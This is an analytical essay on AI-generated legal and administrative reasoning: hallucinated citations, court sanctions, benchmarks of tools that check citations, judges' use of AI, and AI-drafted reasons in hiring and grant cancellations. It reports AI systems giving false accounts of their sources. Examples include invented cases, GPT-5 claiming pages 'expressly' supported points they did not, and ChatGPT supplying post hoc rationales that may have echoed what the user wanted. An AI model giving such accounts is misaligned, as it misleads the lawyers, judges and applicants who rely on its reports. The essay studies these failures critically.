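The answer passes five checks and fails the sixth. Taranukhin and Shwartz call this partial support, because the source supports only a narrower claim, that ordinary civil appeals have a 30-day limit. Their other labels are direct support, support by inference, contradiction, silence on the point, out of scope and unsettled law. *Washington* would count as a contradiction in the Farris brief. A California trial court's order cited as binding law in a Canadian housing dispute would be out of scope, even if its wording closely matched the claim.

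They also assess whether the tool should have answered at all. If the user hadn't named her opponent, a good tool would have asked who it was, or given both time limits and the condition for each. A tool that refuses every question makes no false claims, but it withholds information it could have supported.

None of these checks requires knowing how the model reached its answer, but there is still little evidence for the framework itself. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 answers to six questions by hand and tried their labels on them. This shows that the labels can distinguish a source that is merely real and relevant from one that supports the claim, but not how often actual tools confuse the two. They estimate that a first pass takes 10 to 20 minutes per question in a narrow area of law, and that expert review of a difficult question takes another 20 to 40.

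### The authority that the answer leaves out

Suppose the shopkeeper's lawyer has checked all four links and they hold. But under a second decision that also binds the court, a landlord who accepts rent during negotiations does not grant a new lease, and the shopkeeper was negotiating. The citator will probably lead the lawyer to the second decision if it discusses the first, but otherwise none of his checks will reveal it.

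In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority. A reviewer can check the first kind against the record. Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, because nothing in the output points to what is absent. This is true of a decision that the cited sources never mention, but not of the 60-day limit, which anyone who reads the whole appeal rule will find in the next paragraph. Williams reports that a New York judge considers "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring appellate decisions that control the case, a major problem in AI-generated filings.

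A tool that starts from its answer may look only for decisions that agree with it and miss those that don't. This is the best objection to the claim that how the tool reaches its answer hardly matters. An accurate record of which databases the tool searched, and for what, is worth having because it could reveal such omissions.

But even a faithful and complete rationale could not include the missing decision, because a decision the tool never retrieved had no influence on the answer. The lawyer has to search for contrary decisions himself, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

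Magesh and colleagues found a case in which knowing the true source would have helped more directly. They asked Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court of equity also decide related legal questions. The tool stated the general rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording came from a Missouri decision that appeared only in the search results below the answer, and the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on that point.

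Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations and suppressed any case that the citator had flagged. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed the citation but left the bad law in the answer. A causally faithful citation would have led the lawyer to the overruled case. Without it, a lawyer who treats uncited statements as unproven still has some protection, but has lost the quickest way to discover that this one was wrong.

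### What tests of commercial tools found

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial products between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Each product searched a legal database and passed the results to a language model, which wrote the answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

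The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. For example, "no" is an incorrect answer to the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, is correct about the law but misgrounded. They classed an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited no authority for its main claims.

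| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a 17% error rate, but Lexis+ AI was more reliable when it gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of its answers were incorrect or misgrounded, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

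The headline rates also combine incorrect answers with misgrounded citations (those that don't support the claim), which a lawyer would want to separate. Magesh and colleagues graded citations only when the answer was correct, so many misgrounded citations were counted only as "incorrect". For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, so the answer was incorrect and the citation was misgrounded.

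The causes of errors differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant sources but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its failures. In one answer, it attributed the defendant's policy to the court, which had only described it. A tool can therefore find the right document and still report it incorrectly.

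These results are out of date because the vendors have since changed their products. The rates were also never estimates for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. It adds that both companies disputed the findings, and that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate. The Farris brief shows that CoCounsel could still state the opposite of a court's holding after August 2025, but a single brief can't show how often this happens.

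A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with human lawyers on 200 questions about US law. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four outscored the lawyers but struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions or specific citations. The comparison shows that lawyers also make research errors, but it is little help to a firm choosing between Westlaw and LexisNexis, because the published results include neither company's tool. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public.

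### Whether software can check the citations

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so several researchers have tested whether AI can do it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a set of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided, and most were wrong. The errors were invented cases, mismatched names, altered quotations, wrong page numbers or false accounts of a holding.

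They scored each checker on 390 of the excerpts with three measures:

recall = errors found ÷ all errors present

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags raised

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to search tools, had the highest recall, at 84.4%, but its precision was only 40.8%, which gives an F1 score of 55.0%. For every 100 errors, it would find about 84 and raise more than 120 false flags. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had the highest F1 score, at 68.8%, when it ran on the Opus 4.8 model. It would find about 63 of every 100 errors and raise about 20 false flags.

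F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, but a lawyer about to file a brief may care more about recall. Checking a false flag takes her a few minutes, while a missed error could lose her the point or lead the court to penalize her. She might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower F1 score, if she has time to check its flags. In practice, a larger share of its flags would probably be false, because about a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error, and errors should be much rarer in a carefully written brief.

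GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were harder to check partly because, for many cases, only the commercial services have them. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, failed to find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

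Some lawyers face the same obstacle. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed a lawyer who represented poor defendants, could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database from the state bar. A source that supports a claim protects a client only if someone on the client's side can open it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave each model the text of the cited page, so the model only had to decide whether that text supported the claim. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or just the page number. Across 14 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

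One citation concerned the rule that courts must read a company's statements to investors in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a quotation about context that does not appear on page 371. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the point. These explanations would have falsely reassured a lawyer who read them instead of the pages.

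A wrong page is usually a less serious error than a wrong holding, because the support may be a few pages away. Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, since legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. But the result suggests that the models often judged whether the page was on the right topic rather than whether it supported the claim. That weakness would matter more with a case like *Anthony*, where the topic and result match the claim and only the reasoning differs.

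When Verma gave the models stricter instructions, telling them to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a merely related passage, GPT-5 caught 68.8% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%. But it also rejected 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. Models released since then may do better. However, both studies tested only citations that were present in the text, not whether a checker would notice that the writer had left out a controlling decision. A lawyer would still have to search for contrary authority herself, even if the checker scored perfectly.

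## Who must check a legal rationale, and where checking fails

Courts let lawyers use research tools that nobody can explain, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for everything in it. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats a signature as a promise that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer may use text from a trainee, an encyclopedia or a language model, but she is still responsible if it is wrong.

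The first prominent test came in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. His lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including one called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Judge Castel found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. He attached a copy of Varghese to his opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text along with the opinion and added links from it to other cases that didn't exist. Until both removed the text within days, a lawyer who searched for its wording would have found it in a database she trusted.

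### What the duty covers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that applies its model rules to generative AI. Most states have adapted those rules. The duties it discusses include competence, confidentiality, supervision and candour towards courts, according to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. To meet the duty of competence, a lawyer must understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, and must verify its output. How much she must verify depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who wants summaries of several hundred contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller batch and found it accurate.

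That kind of sampling is not enough for a brief. Before filing, the lawyer must review the tool's analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments, and omissions of controlling authority. The shopkeeper's lawyer would fail the last requirement by missing the second decision on landlords who accept rent during negotiations.

Several states have proposed or adopted explicit rules about citations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) listed the change as not yet adopted in October. The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval on 26 June to amendments under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library reports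 that Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Such rules make invented cases easier to punish, but they may do less about misgrounded citations. A lawyer who relies on the 30-day appeal limit when her client has 60 days has invented nothing and has cited the rule by its correct number. Her mistake still falls under the older duties of competence and candour.

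### Two filings that began with a Westlaw tool

Steven Howe, who filed the CoCounsel briefs for John Farris, told the Sixth Circuit that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. By his account, he had a staff member upload the trial court's documents so the tool could write a first draft, and then spent six hours adding to it. He used the same process for the reply brief. He conceded that he had not adequately verified the draft.

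After finding three false quotations, the judges ordered Howe to send them a copy of every authority he had cited, taken from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to explain any discrepancies. Two of the quotations were the lines from *Washington* and *Anthony* described in the previous section, and the third was attributed to the official commentary on the Sentencing Guidelines. Howe could have found each error by opening the source.

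Howe said he was unfamiliar with the program, and the judges treated that as part of the problem. They wrote that lawyers should know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They also held that he or another lawyer had to supervise the AI's work and could not leave that to "staff". He lost his fee for the appeal, and the court referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who could not afford a lawyer and had a court-appointed one, had to wait while a replacement wrote new briefs.

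A federal court in New York dealt with a similar failure in *Mercante v. Tarzia* on 2 October 2026. According to Demir, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Westlaw also sells access to the decisions themselves, so in both cases the company that supplied the unreliable statement also offered an obvious way to check it.

Once courts find something wrong with a filing, they do ask how it was produced. The Sixth Circuit asked Howe who had written the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations, and it gave him some credit for a frank reply. The Fifth Circuit (2026) fined another lawyer $2,500 for an unverified AI-drafted reply brief, partly because she had not been forthcoming when the court asked. A federal prosecutor blamed false quotations on a draft he had filed by mistake, without disclosing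 that they came from an AI platform. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Lawyers in these disputes must give a causally faithful account of their own conduct, but nobody requires one from the software.

Judges agree on the duty to verify but not on how severely to punish a breach. The law firm Kegler Brown makes this point by comparing *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes heavier penalties from March 2026, when a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months and one in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Such a dismissal may deter other lawyers, but it is a poor way to protect the people for whom the duty exists, because it punishes clients for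 their lawyer's failure to check.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis at two Paris universities, began collecting court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in April 2025. His database listed 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from 2026, according to Demir. By 23 November it listed 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

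In 933 of the October matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The database also has a category for false quotations, and one matter can fall into several categories, so the remaining 58% are not all invented cases. Among the 50 most recent entries in a copy from 30 May, 42 involved something fabricated, 28 involved a misrepresented authority and 26 involved both.

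These figures can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 bad filings would be about 0.2% of a million, but nearly 5% of 50,000. The database's count also depends on what people do. A matter appears only if a tool makes a mistake, the person filing misses it, somebody else notices it, and a judge writes about it. Two equally unreliable tools would therefore produce very different counts if only one tool's users read their sources.

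Charlotin's count is also incomplete. He generally includes a matter only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and discussed the issue more than in passing. If a judge quietly ignores a bad citation, or the parties settle before anyone looks it up, the error is not counted. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Invented cases are probably over-represented, because an opponent discovers one as soon as a search finds nothing, whereas she has to read *Washington* to learn that it was decided the other way.

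The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 had been logged in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the fall, and that there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but Demir, citing Liu and colleagues, notes that invented citations did not decline consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. The count would also fall if newer tools made subtler mistakes that fewer people noticed, or if judges had tired of writing about them.

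### Why people skip a check they could make

Ignorance of the risk no longer explains well why lawyers fail to check AI output. Richard Rollo chaired his Delaware firm's AI subcommittee and was leading the firm's test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. During that test, he used the tool to help draft a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Brinsa recounts that Rollo assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

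When the other side reported fabricated quotations, Rollo's team filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. Even after a specific warning, nobody seems to have compared those descriptions with the decisions. The judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of its safeguards. His clients still won their dispute over legal fees.

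Dividing the work makes it easier for cases to go unread. The partner assumes that the junior has read them, and the junior may think her job is only to confirm that they exist. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

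Checking also takes up the time that the tool was supposed to save. At ten minutes per citation, a brief with 30 citations takes five hours to check. Howe spent about that long on his draft, but he used the time to add material. A lawyer on a fixed fee, or one the government pays at a modest rate, gains nothing immediate from another five hours of work, and most unchecked citations will never cause her trouble.

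Some people can't easily open the sources they need to check. Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer who worked alone, wrote in an email that he could not verify certain citations because he had given up a research subscription that had become too expensive. Judge Katherine Polk Failla called this a convoluted excuse. Feldman had filed false citations on three separate occasions, and in February 2026 she entered default judgment against the client he was defending in a trademark case, as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports. She later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A lawyer who can't get access to a court decision can leave it out, so cost doesn't excuse Feldman, but it helps explain why such filings occur.

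The excuse is stronger for people without lawyers, who accounted for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's data by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that one told a New York court he had no access to specialised legal resources. State judges there have not imposed big fines on such litigants. Even with access to those resources, a tenant fighting an eviction may not be able to tell a court's holding from a passing remark. She is still responsible for the citations in what she signs, so an answer with its limits clearly stated is more useful to her than to a lawyer.

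Fluent text makes checking harder, because an unsupported sentence looks just like a supported one. Demir tested whether language models recognize when none of the answers offered is right. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion, five possible holdings for the case it cited, and a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. Six general language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were cheap models, so the leading ones may do better. But a lawyer who asks one of these models for support will usually get a citation whether or not support exists, and she can't tell from the wording which citation to check first.

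A second model can help a lawyer choose which answers to review. Demir accepted the best general model's answer only when a separate model, built to give a probability for each option, agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent for human review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That trade-off is usually worthwhile for a lawyer, because false alarms do less harm than missed errors. She still has to read the decisions, because about half of the wrong citations got through.

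### When a judge uses the tool

All of this assumes the text is an argument to a court. It doesn't matter what persuaded Farris's lawyer, because an opponent can attack his argument and a judge will decide whether it is good. A judge's opinion, however, is presented as the court's reasons for using its power over someone, and it takes effect before anybody outside the court has tested it.

Suppose the judge in the shopkeeper's case asks a tool for a draft ruling. The draft favours the shopkeeper and cites a binding decision. The judge reads the decision and finds it sound. On one view, she has done her job, regardless of how the tool reached its result. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he often decided hard cases by a hunch and worked out the justification afterwards. In 1961 the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied to judges the distinction between how a conclusion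 is reached and how it is justified. An appeal court reviews the published reasons, not the judge's state of mind, so on this view a tool's suggestion is no worse a starting point than a hunch.

The opposing view is that judges owe the public their real reasons. David Shapiro, a law professor, defended this view in 1987, arguing that reasons restrain judges only if they are sincere. A judge who feels free to misstate her reasons can escape the criticism that the true ones would attract. If she rules against a tenant because she dislikes people who fall behind on rent, but writes only about a clause in the lease, the appeal will be about the clause. Other tenants will also be misled about how to avoid losing.

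The two views are closer than they seem. A judge can be candid without reporting everything that went through her mind, and Hutcheson's hunch does no harm if he would have abandoned it when the justification failed. A workable test is whether the judge believes the reasons she signs and would have ruled differently without them. This test applies causal faithfulness to the judge instead of the software. A judge who works through the draft on the shopkeeper's lease, ready to reject it, can pass even if the software wrote its reasons after its answer. She fails if she signs because the draft reads well, since she is then ruling that way because the software proposed it.

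A sound argument is not enough where the law allows more than one result. A judge may be free to sentence someone to four years or six, and a language model can write a respectable justification for either. Checking the citations would not reveal why the draft gives six years, or whether the judge would have chosen four without it. The defendant is entitled to the judge's own decision, and a draft she reads before deciding may determine it.

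The known failures involve basic errors, such as false quotations and fabricated cases. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders with serious errors, including false quotations in Neals's and references to people unconnected with the case in Wingate's. The judges told Senator Charles Grassley that October that an intern had used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Charlotin lists a California case, *H. C. v. Contreras*, and his entry records a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal rule. He marks AI use by both a lawyer and a judge as implied rather than established. An appeal court reversed the judgment on 28 May 2026.

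People caught these errors because they could compare the orders with the record and the law. If the quotations had been accurate, nobody would have had grounds to ask whether the judge had formed her own view. We therefore can't tell from withdrawn orders how often judges adopt a tool's decision.

Court policies focus on errors that outsiders can find. Demir notes that California's Rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on its use, including how to handle invented output. The rule applies to court staff and to judges' work outside deciding cases, while a separate, non-binding standard covers deciding cases. Verification would have stopped the orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew. To protect the judge's own choice, a policy would also have to govern when she sees the AI's draft, for example by having her write down her provisional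 ruling and main reasons before she requests it.

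## Why the actual reason matters when an applicant is rejected

A rejected job applicant usually gets a standard email, and no general federal law in the United States requires a private employer to tell her why it turned her down. A judge publishes reasons that an appeal court can review, but nobody outside the company examines the employer's reason unless the applicant sues or complains to an agency.

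A rejected applicant can bring either of two kinds of claim under US discrimination law. In a disparate treatment claim, she argues that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex, age or another protected trait, so the dispute is about the employer's actual reason. In a disparate impact claim, she argues that a hiring practice excludes one protected group more than another, whatever the employer intended.

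A false reason is not illegal in itself. The reason given in the payroll clerk's file is that she has never used the payroll program, but her low score came from a three-year gap in her work history. Employers may generally reject people for gaps, or for silly reasons, as long as a protected trait plays no part. But suppose she is 58, and the applicants who got interviews without knowing the program were in their thirties.

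### When a jury disbelieves the stated reason

Courts often handle disparate treatment with a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, had lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer and joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. When he later applied for a mechanic's job there, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

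1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for rejecting him. It does not have to prove the reason at this stage.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning that it is not the employer's real reason.

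For the third step, the Court suggested that Green find out whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something as serious. The payroll clerk can make the same kind of comparison. If younger applicants who had never used the program got interviews, the missing skill does not explain why she was rejected.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury that disbelieves an employer's reason may infer discrimination from that disbelief together with the facts shown at the first step. The jury does not have to, since people lie about their motives for many reasons. The company said it fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping poor attendance records, but he produced evidence that the records were accurate. A jury found age discrimination, an appeal court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it.

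The Court argued in part that the employer is in the best position to put forward the actual reason for its decision. An employer that relies on screening software may not be. The recruiter who rejected the payroll clerk read about the missing skill in the file and believed it. Many courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly held it, so the recruiter has a defence. But if the vendor's records then show that the skill made no difference, and the employer blames the gap instead, its new explanation is true but looks like a cover-up, because courts treat shifting explanations as a sign of pretext.

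An employer that never considered anyone's age can therefore be found to have discriminated by age if the rationale it gives is unfaithful. Under *Reeves*, the employer can avoid this if the evidence conclusively shows some other, lawful reason. To show that, it would need records of what the software did with the clerk's application, which a file of plausible rationales doesn't provide.

In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, Creel and Rynarzewska think juries will be hard on employers who say they relied on a tool in good faith. They cite Pew Research Center data in which more than eight in ten US adults express concern about bias in AI hiring decisions. But general unease about AI is a weak guide to how a jury will judge one employer's evidence, and the settled cases they describe never reached a jury.

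One of those settlements shows how an applicant can get evidence without seeing the software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its system to reject older applicants automatically. By the EEOC's account, one woman applied twice, changing only her date of birth, and got an interview only when she gave the more recent date. The company settled in 2023.

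### When the result matters more than the reason

The payroll clerk may do better by challenging the rule about employment gaps itself. Women take more career breaks than men to care for relatives, so the rule could exclude more of them. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the software puts forward 40 women and 60 men:

impact ratio = women's selection rate ÷ men's selection rate = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

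Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the women can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer as well and that it refuses to adopt, such as asking applicants to explain a gap. (In age cases, the employer has an easier defence. It needs only to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.)

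Even if the rationale is perfectly faithful, and "three-year gap in employment" is the true and complete reason for every rejection, the employer's rule could still be unlawful because a gap is weak evidence of whether someone can run a payroll.

Knowing the actual reason helps the women because they normally have to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. Congress made an exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis, which may let a court treat an opaque program as a single practice. The women could then win without learning that gaps were the cause, and the employer would not know which rule to change to make the program lawful.

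In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Creel and Rynarzewska point out that the order does not affect lawsuits by applicants and that a later administration could reverse it.

### An employer that blamed ChatGPT

A 2026 labour case shows how a judge chooses between competing reasons for a dismissal when one of them may have come from a language model. Daniela Melendez started work at Autofit, a Texas seller of car parts, in September 2024 on $22 an hour. Within days, a colleague who had worked there for nine years asked Melendez what she earned, said she had never made that much herself, and went to ask management for a raise. Autofit dismissed Melendez on 19 October. Federal labour law protects employees who discuss their pay.

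The administrative assistant who dismissed Melendez said that someone else had filled the position and that Melendez's performance had been good. In November, the assistant wrote in response to questions about Melendez's claim for unemployment benefits that Melendez had breached confidentiality and "shared pay details with colleagues". In a later sworn statement, the assistant said this phrase referred to taking other people's sales commissions. At the hearing in March 2026, she said she had asked ChatGPT to make her answer sound professional and had pasted in the result without reading it properly. Autofit's lawyers argued that the company had dismissed Melendez for stealing sales.

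In *Autofit Inc*, Judge Sharon Steckler ruled for Melendez on 10 August 2026. She did not believe that ChatGPT had come up with the pay reason, and asked why it would not have mentioned other sensitive information, such as trade secrets. That argument is weak by itself, because a language model asked to polish a note about an administrative assistant and "sensitive information" could easily add pay as an example. But the witness had not mentioned ChatGPT in her sworn statement, had kept no record of the exchange and had already given a different explanation.

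Steckler's other argument, which is harder to rebut, was that even if ChatGPT had supplied the words, the assistant could have read them, found them inaccurate and taken them out. She treated the answer as Autofit's own admission, and so as direct evidence of why it had dismissed Melendez. She found that Autofit's other reasons were pretexts. For instance, a manager had sworn in July 2025 to one stolen sale and then testified to two, and she concluded that he had not known of the second when Autofit dismissed Melendez.

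The explanation that Autofit most wanted to disown became the best evidence of its actual reason. An employer that has a chatbot draft its rejection notes takes a similar risk, because a court may hold the employer to what the notes say. Steckler recommended that Autofit reinstate Melendez with back pay. The National Labor Relations Board's list *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* shows the case as awaiting the Board's decision, and a judge's ruling of this kind does not bind other cases unless the Board adopts it.

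### Grants that ChatGPT screened

In the Autofit case, ChatGPT at most worded a reason for a decision that people had already made. It had a larger role in April 2025, when officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The case concerns money that the government had already awarded, so it bears on hiring only by analogy, but it has an unusually full record of how officials used a language model to screen people's work.

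Agency staff had already rated the grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wanted to find more to cancel among those staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", then give an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

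The replies included a "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes and another for a whaling museum because it planned an "inclusive and impactful experience". ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but "No" for a programme for veterans in West Texas, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". The two projects differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test, but comparing them suggests an influence that readers could not detect from the second explanation alone.

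Fox's instructions gave reason to doubt ChatGPT's explanations. They required it to give its verdict first, so unless it had reasoned out of sight beforehand, the explanation was a post hoc rationale that came too late to affect the verdict. McMahon suspected something similar, remarking that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons just to satisfy what it inferred the user wanted. Yet elsewhere she treats the explanations as showing why ChatGPT classified hundreds of grants as it did, which assumes they were faithful.

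Her conclusion holds despite that inconsistency because it depends on what the officials did. Fox copied the explanations into the lists of grants to cancel, and neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant. He also defended some of the classifications under oath. For example, he agreed that a documentary on an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it focused on one race. Whatever had produced ChatGPT's answer, the officials had adopted the reason and acted on it. McMahon therefore rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT, which she called its "chosen instrument".

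The people who lost their grants learned none of this from the cancellation letters. One version said their grants no longer met the agency's priorities and failed to comply with their terms, though nobody had found any individual recipient non-compliant. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which also did not mention ChatGPT, and then about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. She wrote that without the additional documents, she could not tell whether the stated justifications reflected how the decisions were actually made.

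Creel and Rynarzewska expect employers to blame their software in the same way and to have no more success. That seems likely where an employer writes the prompt and copies out the answers. The comparison is weaker for an employer that buys a finished screening product, because it did not choose the criterion and may not know it. Also, the constitutional rules that McMahon applied restrain governments, not private companies. Her point about evidence applies more easily to hiring, because a rejected applicant will seldom discover the actual reason unless a court orders the employer or vendor to hand over its records.

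### The suits against Workday and Eightfold

Since 2023, Derek Mobley has been suing Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected for all of them, often within hours. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, adds the allegation that the software blocked him before employers had considered him.

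These are still allegations, and the rulings so far concern whether the case can go ahead. In July 2024 the court let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. It reasoned that treating software decisions differently from human ones would gut discrimination law. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join a nationwide age claim. In March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants.

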